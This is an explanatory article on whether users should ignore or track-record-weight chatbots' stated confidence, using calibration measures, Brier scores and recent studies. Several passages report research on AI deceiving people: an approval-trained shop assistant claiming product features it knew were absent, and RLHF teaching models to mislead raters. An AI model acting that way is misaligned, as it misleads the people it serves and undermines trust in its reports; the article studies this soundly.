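# Should users ignore an AI model's stated confidence or weight it by its track record?

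## What a model's confidence is and how it is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can state how sure they are of an answer. Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot whether a client may deduct a certain expense, and it answers "yes", gives a sentence of reasoning, and adds "I'm 90% sure". The bookkeeper can file the return on that basis or spend half an hour looking up the rule. The choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right, and it is not obvious how much the "90%" should affect the bookkeeper's estimate of that. One view is that the bookkeeper should ignore it. Another is that the bookkeeper should weight it by how often the chatbot has been right when it said "90%", which could mean giving it a lot of weight or very little. Most of the tools for comparing these views come from meteorologists, who faced a similar problem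 with human forecasters who gave a percentage chance of rain.

### Tone, stated confidence and token probability

People use the word "confidence" for at least three properties of a chatbot's answer. One is tone, which every user encounters. A fluent answer without hedges sounds confident but includes no probability, so anyone who wants to compare tone with accuracy must first decide what probability a phrase like "it is clear that" stands for.

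A model's stated confidence is the probability it gives, in words or numbers, that its answer is right. Models usually state it only when asked. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked each time for a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 meant complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Such numbers may not follow the rules of probability. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models' confidence in the four options of a question added up to well over 100% on average, even though only one option could be right. When the options were presented as the model's own answers, the total ranged from roughly 198% to 315%, depending on how confidence was measured.

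A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These token probabilities are internal to the model, but a researcher with access to them can see how probable the model's answer was as a piece of text. That is not quite the probability that the answer is true, and it changes with the surrounding words. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept answers from five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

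Few users can consult token probabilities. Hsiao (2026) notes in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them to outside programmers and that Google stopped providing them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while several OpenAI models still did. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), OpenAI's newer Astra model returned only an error message when they were requested. Seven of the nine models in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) did not provide them either.

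Stated confidence also depends on more than token probabilities. On a hard ten-option exam, the models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probabilities for the same questions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traced part of the variation in stated confidence to internal activity just after the answer, activity that the token probabilities could not account for. To learn how often answers with a stated confidence of 90% are correct, a user therefore has to test stated confidence directly, because evidence about the other two kinds of confidence is not enough.

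### Three ways to use a stated 90%

Suppose the bookkeeper has recorded 200 of the chatbot's earlier answers and has since learned which were right. The chatbot stated 90% confidence in 100 of them, and 80 were right. It stated 60% confidence in the other 100, and 50 were right. Its base rate, the share of all its answers that were right, is 130 out of 200, or 65%. The chatbot now states 90% confidence in its answer about the deduction.

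Under face-value reliance, a user treats the stated 90% as a 90% chance that the answer is right. Under blanket discounting, stated confidence makes no difference to how far the user relies on the answer, so the bookkeeper still puts the chance at 65%. Under track-record weighting, the user replaces the stated figure with the share of past answers at that level that were right, here 80%. A bookkeeper who files whenever the chance is above 75% would therefore file under face-value reliance or track-record weighting, but would spend half an hour checking the rules under blanket discounting.

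A discounter ignores the model's stated confidence but can still use its answers by relying on the base rate. If the chatbot had been right on 190 of the 200 answers, a discounter would put every new answer at 95% and file on all of them, including any that came with a "60%". The bookkeeper could still trust some answers more than others on other grounds, such as the topic or whether a cited rule turns out to exist. Discounting only rules out treating two answers differently because of their stated confidence. Someone with no record has to guess the base rate, perhaps from published tests, but a discounter needs only that one figure, while track-record weighting needs one for each level of confidence.

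### Calibration and resolution

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right at each level of confidence. For example, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. The bookkeeper's chatbot is poorly calibrated, since it is right on only 80% of the answers to which it gives 90%, and on 50% of those to which it gives 60%. Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the share of answers that are right, which for this chatbot is 75% minus 65%, or 10 percentage points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar average gap across eleven models, which stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Because overconfidence is an average, errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model whose confidence is far too high on hard questions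 and far too low on easy ones can have an overconfidence of zero and still be badly calibrated.

Calibration is a property of a group of answers. If a model is 90% confident that an expense is deductible, learning whether it is deductible cannot show whether 90% was the right number. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using small simulated worlds, including one about companies defaulting on debt, where the exact probability for each case can be calculated and compared with the one the model reports. Real questions don't come with an exact probability, so users have to pool answers and count how many were correct.

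Resolution is how much the share of right answers differs between levels of stated confidence. The bookkeeper's chatbot has some, because its 90% answers were right 80% of the time and its 60% answers only 50%. Calibration is not enough without resolution. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who had said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated, since it rained 30% of the time, but those forecasts could not have helped anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella.

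*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls forecasts of this kind, which only repeat the long-run frequency, "calibrated by construction". A chatbot that was right 65% of the time and attached "65%" to every answer would have perfect calibration but zero resolution, and a discounter would learn nothing new from the number. Near-zero resolution does occur in practice. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six current models misjudging authors' ages, found that for five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong.

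Many papers report AUROC, a measure closely related to resolution. Kim and Kang define it as the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer received higher confidence than every wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a model that stated 97% for all its right answers and 96% for all its wrong ones would score a perfect 1.

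### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a single number. For the Brier score, write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

and lower is better. A right answer at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. Stating 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's original formula added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice the modern ones for the same forecasts.

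The logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, is the logarithm of the probability given to what turned out true:

logarithmic score = ln p if the answer was right, ln(1 − p) if it was wrong

A higher logarithmic score is better, and the best possible value is zero. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. When the stated confidence in a wrong answer rises from 90% to 99%, its Brier penalty rises from 0.81 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, while its logarithmic score falls from −2.3 to −4.6. A wrong answer at a stated 100% scores minus infinity, which makes the average minus infinity too, however good the other answers are. Some chatbots state 100% fairly often, so anyone who uses the logarithmic score on them has to cap their stated confidence below 100%.

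Both are proper scoring rules, which means that their expected value is best when the report is the reporter's true probability. For the Brier score the proof is short. Let q be the true probability that the answer is right. With probability q the cost is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it is p², so the expected cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not contain p, so the stated confidence does not affect it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. If the true probability is 80%, stating either 70% or 90% adds 0.01 to the expected penalty.

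Many sensible-looking scores fail this test. Suppose a score awards p points for a right answer and 1 − p for a wrong one. The expected award is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which is a straight line in p and slopes upwards whenever q is above one half. A reporter whose true probability was 60% would therefore do best by stating 100%. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the general version of this linear score is improper.

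The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. This doesn't show that a chatbot's stated confidence is honest, because calculating a score after the event has no effect on what the chatbot states next. Whether the model's training favoured good scores is a separate question.

### What the Brier score is made of

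One number cannot tell a user whether a poor score comes from bad calibration or from a lack of resolution. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, supplied the standard way of separating them:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + outcome uncertainty

To compute the parts, sort the answers into groups by stated confidence. For each group, let w be its fraction of all the answers, P the confidence stated and a the share that were right, and let b be the base rate. Then

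miscalibration = sum over groups of w(P − a)²

resolution = sum over groups of w(a − b)²

outcome uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Meteorologists call the miscalibration term "reliability", which is confusing because a higher value is worse. For the bookkeeper's chatbot, the three parts are 0.010, 0.0225 and 0.2275, and the Brier score is 0.215.

Outcome uncertainty is the Brier score a model would get if it gave its base rate, the share of its answers that are right, as its confidence in every answer. It is largest when half the answers are right and shrinks as a model approaches always right or always wrong. Comparing raw Brier scores across models therefore takes some care. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured the same Brier score, 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini was right on 82.7% of the questions, so stating its base rate every time would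 have scored about 0.143. Claude was right on 76.0%, so the same approach would have scored about 0.182. Despite the equal Brier scores, Claude's stated confidence improved on its base rate by roughly twice as much as Gemini's did.

A user can correct miscalibration without changing the model, for example by reading "90%" as 80% and "60%" as 50%. But relabelling cannot create resolution. If the model's right and wrong answers carry the same mix of stated percentages, a user can learn this from its track record but cannot use the record to fix it.

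In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert derives the formula by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts: the ones issued, the same ones after recalibration (each replaced by the observed frequency for its group), and a constant forecast of the base rate. Face-value reliance uses the issued forecasts, track-record weighting uses the recalibrated ones, and blanket discounting uses the base rate. Miscalibration is the face-value score minus the track-record score, and resolution is the blanket-discounting score minus the track-record score. Face-value reliance therefore beats blanket discounting exactly when resolution exceeds miscalibration.

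Resolution narrowly exceeds miscalibration for the bookkeeper's chatbot, but in a real case miscalibration was far larger. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis and state its chance of settling each one. The model gave these forecasts before attempting the conjectures, whereas the bookkeeper's chatbot gives its confidence in a finished answer, but the arithmetic is the same. On the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, the average stated chance was 62%, and the model solved nine, or 10%. With the study's five confidence bands, Murphy's formulas give a miscalibration of 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an outcome uncertainty of 0.093.

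| Policy | Brier score, bookkeeper's chatbot | Brier score, conjectures of Khaitan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Face-value reliance | 0.215 | 0.351 |
| Blanket discounting | 0.228 | 0.093 |
| Track-record weighting | 0.205 | 0.083 |

Resolution cannot exceed outcome uncertainty, and in both columns it is about a tenth of that limit. The two cases differ almost entirely in miscalibration. The stated chances for the conjectures were so inflated that a person who believed them would have done worse than one who said 50% every time. The order of the numbers was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.714.

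The bottom row of the table is biased in favor of track-record weighting, because it uses the same outcomes to calculate the corrected figures and to score them. Scored this way, track-record weighting cannot do worse than either alternative, as Siegert points out for recalibrated forecasts in general. It can do worse on new answers, particularly when the groups are small. None of this is specific to squared errors, because *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) showed that every proper score, including the logarithmic score, splits into the same three parts.

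### Expected calibration error and its bins

Papers on language models often lead with a different figure, expected calibration error. To compute it, an analyst sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the absolute gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The bookkeeper's chatbot has an error of 0.10, which is appealingly easy to read as "off by ten points on average". But the figure measures only calibration. The chatbot that attaches its base rate to every answer gets a perfect zero, so a user cannot tell from a low value whether the confidence helps sort good answers from bad.

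The expected calibration error also depends on where the analyst draws the bins. Suppose a model states 82% confidence on 100 answers, of which 92 are right, and 88% on another 100, of which 78 are right. With ten equal bins, all 200 answers fall in the bin from 80% to 90%. Average confidence and the share right are both 85%, so the error is zero, even though the model was less accurate when it stated higher confidence. With twenty equal bins, the two groups fall in separate bins, each is off by ten points, and the error is 0.10.

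The choice of bins matters less for the conjectures. Every band there was overconfident, so there was no underconfidence to offset the overconfidence, and merging all five bands into one would have left the error of 0.513 practically unchanged. Most cases lie somewhere in between. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), going from ten bins to twenty changed the measured error of GPT-5.2 on a standard exam by up to about 13% of its value, because the model's reports clustered at figures such as 90, 95 and 100, and a small shift in a boundary moved many answers at once. Michael and colleagues put reports of exactly 100% in a separate bin. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that binned estimates are biased, and that no method can guarantee a good estimate of the true error from a finite sample without some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence.

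If a model habitually uses only a handful of round numbers, a user can make each number its own group instead of drawing boundaries. Some groups will be tiny, though. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the top band held a single conjecture, at 90%, and the model failed to solve it. Weighting strictly by that record would put the next 90% forecast at zero.

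## The case for ignoring what a model says about its own certainty

A user who ignores stated confidence never has to rely on such a thin record. People who favor ignoring it mostly argue more broadly that a chatbot's words are weak evidence about the world, and ignoring the percentage follows from that. The Courts of New Zealand, for example, warn in their *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI in Courts and Tribunals* (2023) that a chatbot's output is what it predicts to be the most likely combination of words, and that convincing output may still be wrong. QCAT, a civil tribunal in Queensland, gives people without legal training much the same description in *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and adds that chatbots cannot predict a case's chance of success. A stated 90% is also output, so a litigant who takes this advice has no reason to read it as a measurement.

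### Stated confidence as generated text

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) write in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that when a user asks a model how confident it is, "the answer is more text". They argue that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often those people turn out to be right. Someone who writes "I'm 90% sure" on a forum rarely comes back to report the result. All three work with a company developing a different kind of model for quantitative decisions, so they have a commercial interest in the claim, but their argument can be judged separately from that interest.

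The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) made a more sweeping case, arguing that ChatGPT produces "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. If so, a chatbot's "90%" gives users little reason to trust its answer. Routledge's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025) objects that something with no understanding can still track the truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, after the words "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most probable next word is also the one that makes the sentence true. Routledge's longer reply, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), argues that earlier responses by Fisher, by Tigard, and by Gunkel and Coghlan had not fully answered the original argument on its own terms.

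Hicks and colleagues allow that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance. Their claim is about how the text is produced, and it leaves open whether the text is true. It also applies to the answer as much as to the percentage. The chatbot's "yes" about the deduction is generated text too, and a discounter still relies on it as far as the base rate allows. To use the answer and ignore the percentage, a discounter needs a reason to think that answers are more reliable than percentages. One decent reason is that tax rules appear many times in the text that models learn from, whereas hardly any of that text could show how often this particular model is right about tax.

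The strength of that reason depends on what else the model has learned from. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli then trained one copy of the model to state high confidence on questions it usually got right and low confidence on the others. A second copy was trained the same way, but with the confidence figures shuffled at random among the questions. On 1,000 new questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.774 for the first copy and 0.501 for the second. Both copies produced their percentages as text, but only the first copy's helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

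The result is exploratory. Cacioli's planned version of the experiment left out the questions the model usually got wrong, leaving hardly any examples of low confidence, and AUROC fell to 0.509. In the version that worked, the model almost always stated 5% or 95%, and its accuracy dropped from 57% to 50%. Still, the result is enough to show that a percentage can be informative even though it is generated text. Vandeventer and colleagues accept something close to this, since they grant that people with checked answers can calibrate a model's confidence from outside.

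### What training on human approval rewards

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict their choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with that model. If raters mark down answers that hedge, the chatbot learns not to hedge. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical essay, argues that this happens, and that training rewards fluent, confident answers over restrained ones.

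The evidence on wording mostly shows a penalty for hedging rather than a reward for emphasis. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared plain statements with versions that contained emphatic phrases or hedges. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human raters behind such models also showed no preference for emphasis, but they did mark down hedging. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested numerical confidence by keeping the answer the same and changing only the confidence score after it. Although the scores were random, every reward model tested tended to favour the high ones.

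*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how training for user satisfaction changed a model's claims. The assistant helped customers in a simulated shop who wanted a product with a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what it knew about the product. When the assistant had no information about the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before the training and 84.5% afterwards. When the assistant knew that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Customers' ratings also rose.

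Overconfidence has causes besides training on human approval. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers rewarded a Qwen model only for correct answers to maths problems, with no human raters, and a measure of its overconfidence still rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Tests may contribute too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. However, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that when the reward depended on true correctness, people's approval of wrong answers rose much less than under ordinary approval training.

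The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot makes its stated percentages much less reliable, at least in open models whose earlier versions researchers can test. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared six models before and after this training and found that the average expected calibration error of those percentages rose from 0.39 to 0.61. These values are high partly because the models had to rate all four options of each question, three of them wrong. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that confidence rose in three further pairs of models with little change in accuracy. The training method also matters. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made confidence a poor guide before a model had reasoned through a problem, but a better guide afterwards than the other methods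 did.

This evidence is a strong reason not to take a model's stated confidence at face value, but a weaker reason to ignore it entirely, because a user who knows the model's track record can correct inflated figures. The correction becomes less useful if training also shrinks the gap between the confidence a model states when it is right and when it is wrong. In Liang and colleagues' shop experiment, training nearly eliminated the gap. Before training, the assistant claimed the feature 7.4 times as often when the product had it as when the product lacked it. Afterwards, the ratio was 1.4.

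### When nearly every answer gets 95% or more

Some models' stated confidence is even less useful because it is high for nearly every answer. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave seven small chat models 524 trivia questions and asked them to state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. The models had between three and nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and most answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. On average, they stated 95% confidence or more for 91.7% of their answers. Two of them never stated less than 50% in more than 500 answers.

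All seven models Cacioli tested failed a screen borrowed from personality testing, where similar checks catch people who tick the same box for every question. The screen is rather crude, because it only checks whether confidence is above or below 50%. A model that stated 97% for every right answer and 60% for every wrong one would fail it, despite a perfect AUROC. But the models' confidence also looks weak without the screen. Their AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so their confidence did carry some information, but nearly all of it was in the few answers given less than top confidence.

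A rough calculation shows how little a record would then add. Suppose a model is right 65% of the time overall, states 95% or more for 92% of its answers, and is right on only a quarter of the rest. The share of its high-confidence answers that are right is

(0.65 − 0.08 × 0.25) / 0.92 = 0.68

For 92 answers out of 100, track-record weighting moves the estimate from 65% to 68%, which will rarely change what anyone does. This doesn't apply to the uncommon low confidence figures, and a user could heed those while ignoring the high ones.

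Stated confidence also tends to fail where users most need a warning. On the hard exam in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, it was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. In the worst cases, the model was often wrong and its token probabilities were spread over several options, but its stated confidence stayed high. Easier tests showed no consistent problem of this kind.

It might seem that developers could fix this by training models with a proper scoring rule. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tried it on Qwen3-8B. Each right answer earned one point, and the researchers deducted the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise. The reason is that this kind of training only strengthens figures that the model actually tries. Let πᵢ be the probability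 that the model states figure i, uᵢ the expected reward for stating it, and J the average expected reward over all figures. Then the push on figure i in each step of training is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

If the model states 95% confidence in 99 cases out of 100, its probability of stating any other figure is tiny, so training barely pushes it towards 40%, even where 40% would score far better. Instead, the model mostly moved between a few high figures, which corrected its average confidence but didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two maths benchmarks, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

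Wang and colleagues improved both calibration and AUROC under five different training methods by first training the model on examples spread evenly over the whole confidence scale. Developers can therefore change a model's tendency to report near-maximum confidence, and that tendency may not extend to other prompts or larger models. Cacioli tested one simple request for a percentage, and notes that a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters gave more varied figures. Asking for words instead of numbers did not help. When Cacioli offered ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", five of the seven models stopped answering the trivia questions properly and their accuracy fell below 5%.

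### What a model represents and what it states

A model may contain better information about its own accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They had each model attempt every question 50 times and recorded the share of correct attempts. They then fitted one probe, here a weighted sum of the activations, to predict that share, and another to predict the percentage the model stated when asked only for its confidence.

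On new questions, the first probe accounted for 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second for 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The weights of each probe define a direction among the activations, and the two directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. These figures are for the version of Qwen without chat training, and Miao and Ungar report the same pattern in all three models. They also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was between 76° and 80°, about the same as for sets chosen at random.

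Stated confidence can still be related to accuracy when the two probes are perpendicular. The axes on a chart of people's height and weight are perpendicular, yet taller people tend to be heavier. More exactly, let w and v be the weight vectors of the two probes and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary together. The covariance between the probes' readings is wᵀΣv, which can be large even when wᵀv is zero. The geometry suggests that the model computes the two quantities separately, but only a comparison of stated confidence with correct answers can show how much they differ.

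In Cacioli's work on Gemma 3 4B, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 before any extra training. On the same questions, the spread of its token probabilities reached 0.701 and the best probe of its activations reached 0.837. Liang and colleagues saw a similar gap in their shop experiment, where approval training changed the assistant's claims much more than the probabilities it assigned internally.

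Miao and Ungar also found that the result depends on what the prompt asks for. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were partly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply, the similarity was negative, reaching −0.63. This second result may not apply to ordinary chatbot use, because the prompt asked for the rating before the solution, whereas users normally see a percentage after the answer.

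People with access to a model's activations can use this information to correct its stated confidence. Miao and Ungar read the accuracy estimate off the first probe and adjusted the model's activations until its stated confidence matched, which cut Mistral's expected calibration error from 35.1% to 3.3%. Users of a commercial chatbot can't do this. For them, the finding explains how a capable model can give poor percentages and is a reason to hope for better ones. But the experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters, so they don't show whether users should ignore a particular larger model's percentages.

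### A rule that needs no record of confidence

The best argument for ignoring a model's stated confidence is that the rule is simple and hard to manipulate, however the model works inside. Nobody can change a user's estimate by changing a figure the user ignores. This matters because stated confidence is easy to change. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that models stated confidence 18 percentage points higher, on average, when the conversation presented an answer as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. For one Qwen model the difference was 35 points. Miao and Ungar added eleven different notes to a request for confidence, and collected questions on which some notes produced figures below 25% and others above 75%. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, a light rewording of the prompt made one Mistral model stop giving a readable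 figure for over 95% of its answers on three of five datasets.

A company that wanted users to trust its chatbot could add a hidden instruction to state higher confidence percentages. Users who ignore these percentages would not be affected, though a confident tone or a bad answer could still mislead them.

The rule also has the best worst case. Suppose a user knows the base rate b but has no idea how confidence relates to correctness. A discounter who puts every answer at b gets an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), whatever confidence the model states. Any other policy turns stated confidence c into some estimate r(c). If the model's confidence happens to be unrelated to correctness, the expected score of that policy is

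b(1 − b) + average of (r(c) − b)²

This is worse than the discounter's score unless r(c) always equals b, so no other policy can guarantee a score as good. A discounter whose guess at the base rate is off by ten percentage points scores only 0.01 worse.

A guarantee against the worst case appeals mainly to people who know nothing about the case they are in. The bookkeeper has 200 checked answers, enough to work out how much time discounting wastes. A check takes half an hour and the threshold for filing is 75%, so a wrong filing must be as bad as two hours of lost work, because a 25% risk of losing two hours is an expected loss of half an hour. On the 100 answers with a stated 90%, the discounter spends 50 hours checking. Filing them all would produce 20 errors, equivalent to 40 hours. Discounting therefore wastes ten hours over 200 answers, or three minutes an answer.

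That is a modest drawback for a rule that takes no effort. But a bookkeeper who checks every answer anyway could build the record by writing down the stated confidence and the result each time, and would then have little reason not to use it.

The case for ignoring stated confidence is strongest where nobody will ever find out which answers were right. A chatbot's explanation of why a client's late business partner signed a contract in 1987 may come with a stated confidence of 85%, but there can be no track record for such answers. A user who takes the 85% into account must guess both how often such answers are right and how far the figure should change that estimate. A user who ignores it has to make only the first guess.

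### What would refute the position

Stated confidence can carry some information, since even the seven saturated models did slightly better than chance. People who favor discounting it across the board need to show only that the information is too slight or too unstable to be worth using. A fair test would set a rule in advance for turning a model's stated confidence into a chance of being right, then score that rule and the base rate on new answers. Discounting would be the wrong policy for that model and kind of question if the rule got a clearly better Brier score, kept its lead when users worded their requests differently, and improved predictions enough to justify the work of checking answers. If the share of right answers was about the same at every level of confidence, discounting would be the right policy.

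Small models that state 95% for nearly everything are unlikely to pass such a test by a useful margin. Results for large current models vary too much to support a general verdict. Someone who favors ignoring stated confidence can accept the test and still point out that most people who ask a chatbot a question will never run it.

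## The case for weighting confidence by track record

A user who tests a chatbot can measure how reliable its stated confidence is. Suppose they check 100 answers. The chatbot stated 95% confidence in 60 of them, and 54 of those were right. It stated 70% in the other 40, and 18 were right. Overall, 72% of the answers were right, but the average stated confidence was 85%, so the chatbot was overconfident by 13 percentage points. Using its stated percentages as they are gives a Brier score of 0.1795, where lower is better. Using 72% for every answer gives 0.2016, and replacing 95% with 90% and 70% with 45%, the observed accuracy at each level, gives 0.153.

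Suppose for now that 90% and 45% are the chatbot's true long-run accuracy rates, and that the next 100 answers will split the same way. Checking an answer takes two minutes, and a user loses ten minutes to each unchecked error. Checking everything would take 200 minutes. Trusting everything would lose 280, because all 28 errors would get through. A user who relies on the answers stated at 95% and checks the other 40 would lose 60 minutes to six errors and spend 80 minutes checking, for a total of 140. The stated percentages are much too high, but using them still saves an hour compared with checking everything.

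### Why a free signal cannot hurt

The saving is an instance of a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, restates the proof, which is short when written in terms of costs. Relying on the 60 answers at 95% costs 60 minutes and checking them costs 120. Relying on the 40 answers at 70% costs 220 minutes and checking them costs 80. Someone who ignores confidence has to treat all the answers alike, and at best pays

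min(60 + 220, 120 + 80) = 200

Someone who looks at the confidence first can choose separately for each level, and pays

min(60, 120) + min(220, 80) = 140

Choosing separately for each confidence level can never do worse on average than making one choice for all of them, because the user can still make the same choice every time. It does better if no single choice is best at every level. This holds for any number of actions and confidence levels, and for any payoffs. Good was writing about whether to gather new evidence, whereas a stated confidence is already on the screen. But Good also treated the evidence a person already has as a kind of record, and consulting that record as another free observation.

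Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, cite Blackwell (1951) for the idea that a prediction is worth what people gain from the decisions they make with it. Blackwell's own theorem is that no rational user does better with a scrambled version of a signal than with the original, whatever the decision. Ignoring stated confidence has the same effect as scrambling it completely.

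The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note that wasn't published until after 1986, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published another in 1931. Torsell illustrates Hosiasson's argument with a bag of coloured coins. A coin from the bag lands heads half the time on average, but red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue coins 30%. A bettor who sees the colour before each flip can bet on heads for red and tails for blue. The colour helps the bettor even though it isn't a statement about anything, and a model's "95%" can help a user in the same way.

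In one version of the argument, Hosiasson assumed that the bettor's probabilities equal the actual frequencies. Under that assumption, the better-informed bettor actually gains at least as much over the whole series, not just in expectation. The example of the 100 answers depends on the same assumption.

Even so, six of the 60 answers the user doesn't check will be wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any standard for appropriate reliance has to allow for how little the person knew when deciding. By that standard, relying on those six answers was still appropriate.

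### Where face-value reliance does worse than distrust

How sure a user needs to be depends on what a check and an error cost. Relying on an answer is cheaper than checking it when the chance that it is right exceeds

threshold = 1 − (cost of a check / cost of an unchecked error)

If checking an answer takes two minutes and an error wastes ten, checking saves time on average only when the answer is less than 80% likely to be right. The stated 95% and the true 90% are both above that threshold, and the stated 70% and the true 45% are both below it, so correcting the percentages doesn't change which answers to check. Correction matters only when the threshold falls between a stated figure and the true one.

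| Cost of an unchecked error (minutes) | Threshold | Blanket discounting | Face-value reliance | Track-record weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 6 | 67% | 168 | 168 | 116 |
| 10 | 80% | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| 30 | 93% | 200 | 260 | 200 |
| 60 | 97% | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The last three columns give the total time in minutes for 100 answers. When an error wastes 30 minutes, someone who believes the stated 95% skips 60 checks, loses 180 minutes to the six errors, and spends 80 minutes checking the other answers. That is an hour more than ignoring the percentages and checking everything would take. Someone who knows that "95%" means 90% also checks everything, so the percentages make no difference. When an error wastes six minutes, someone who believes the stated percentages goes wrong at the other level, relying on answers at "70%" that are right only 45% of the time.

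The theorem covers only free information, and building a record takes work. According to Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, the standard reply to supposed exceptions to the theorem is that the learning in them is not really free. Here the extra time is small, even for someone who discounts stated confidence and would otherwise check nothing. If each error wastes six minutes, checking 100 answers to build a record takes 32 minutes more than relying on them. Using the record would save that much time within about 62 further answers.

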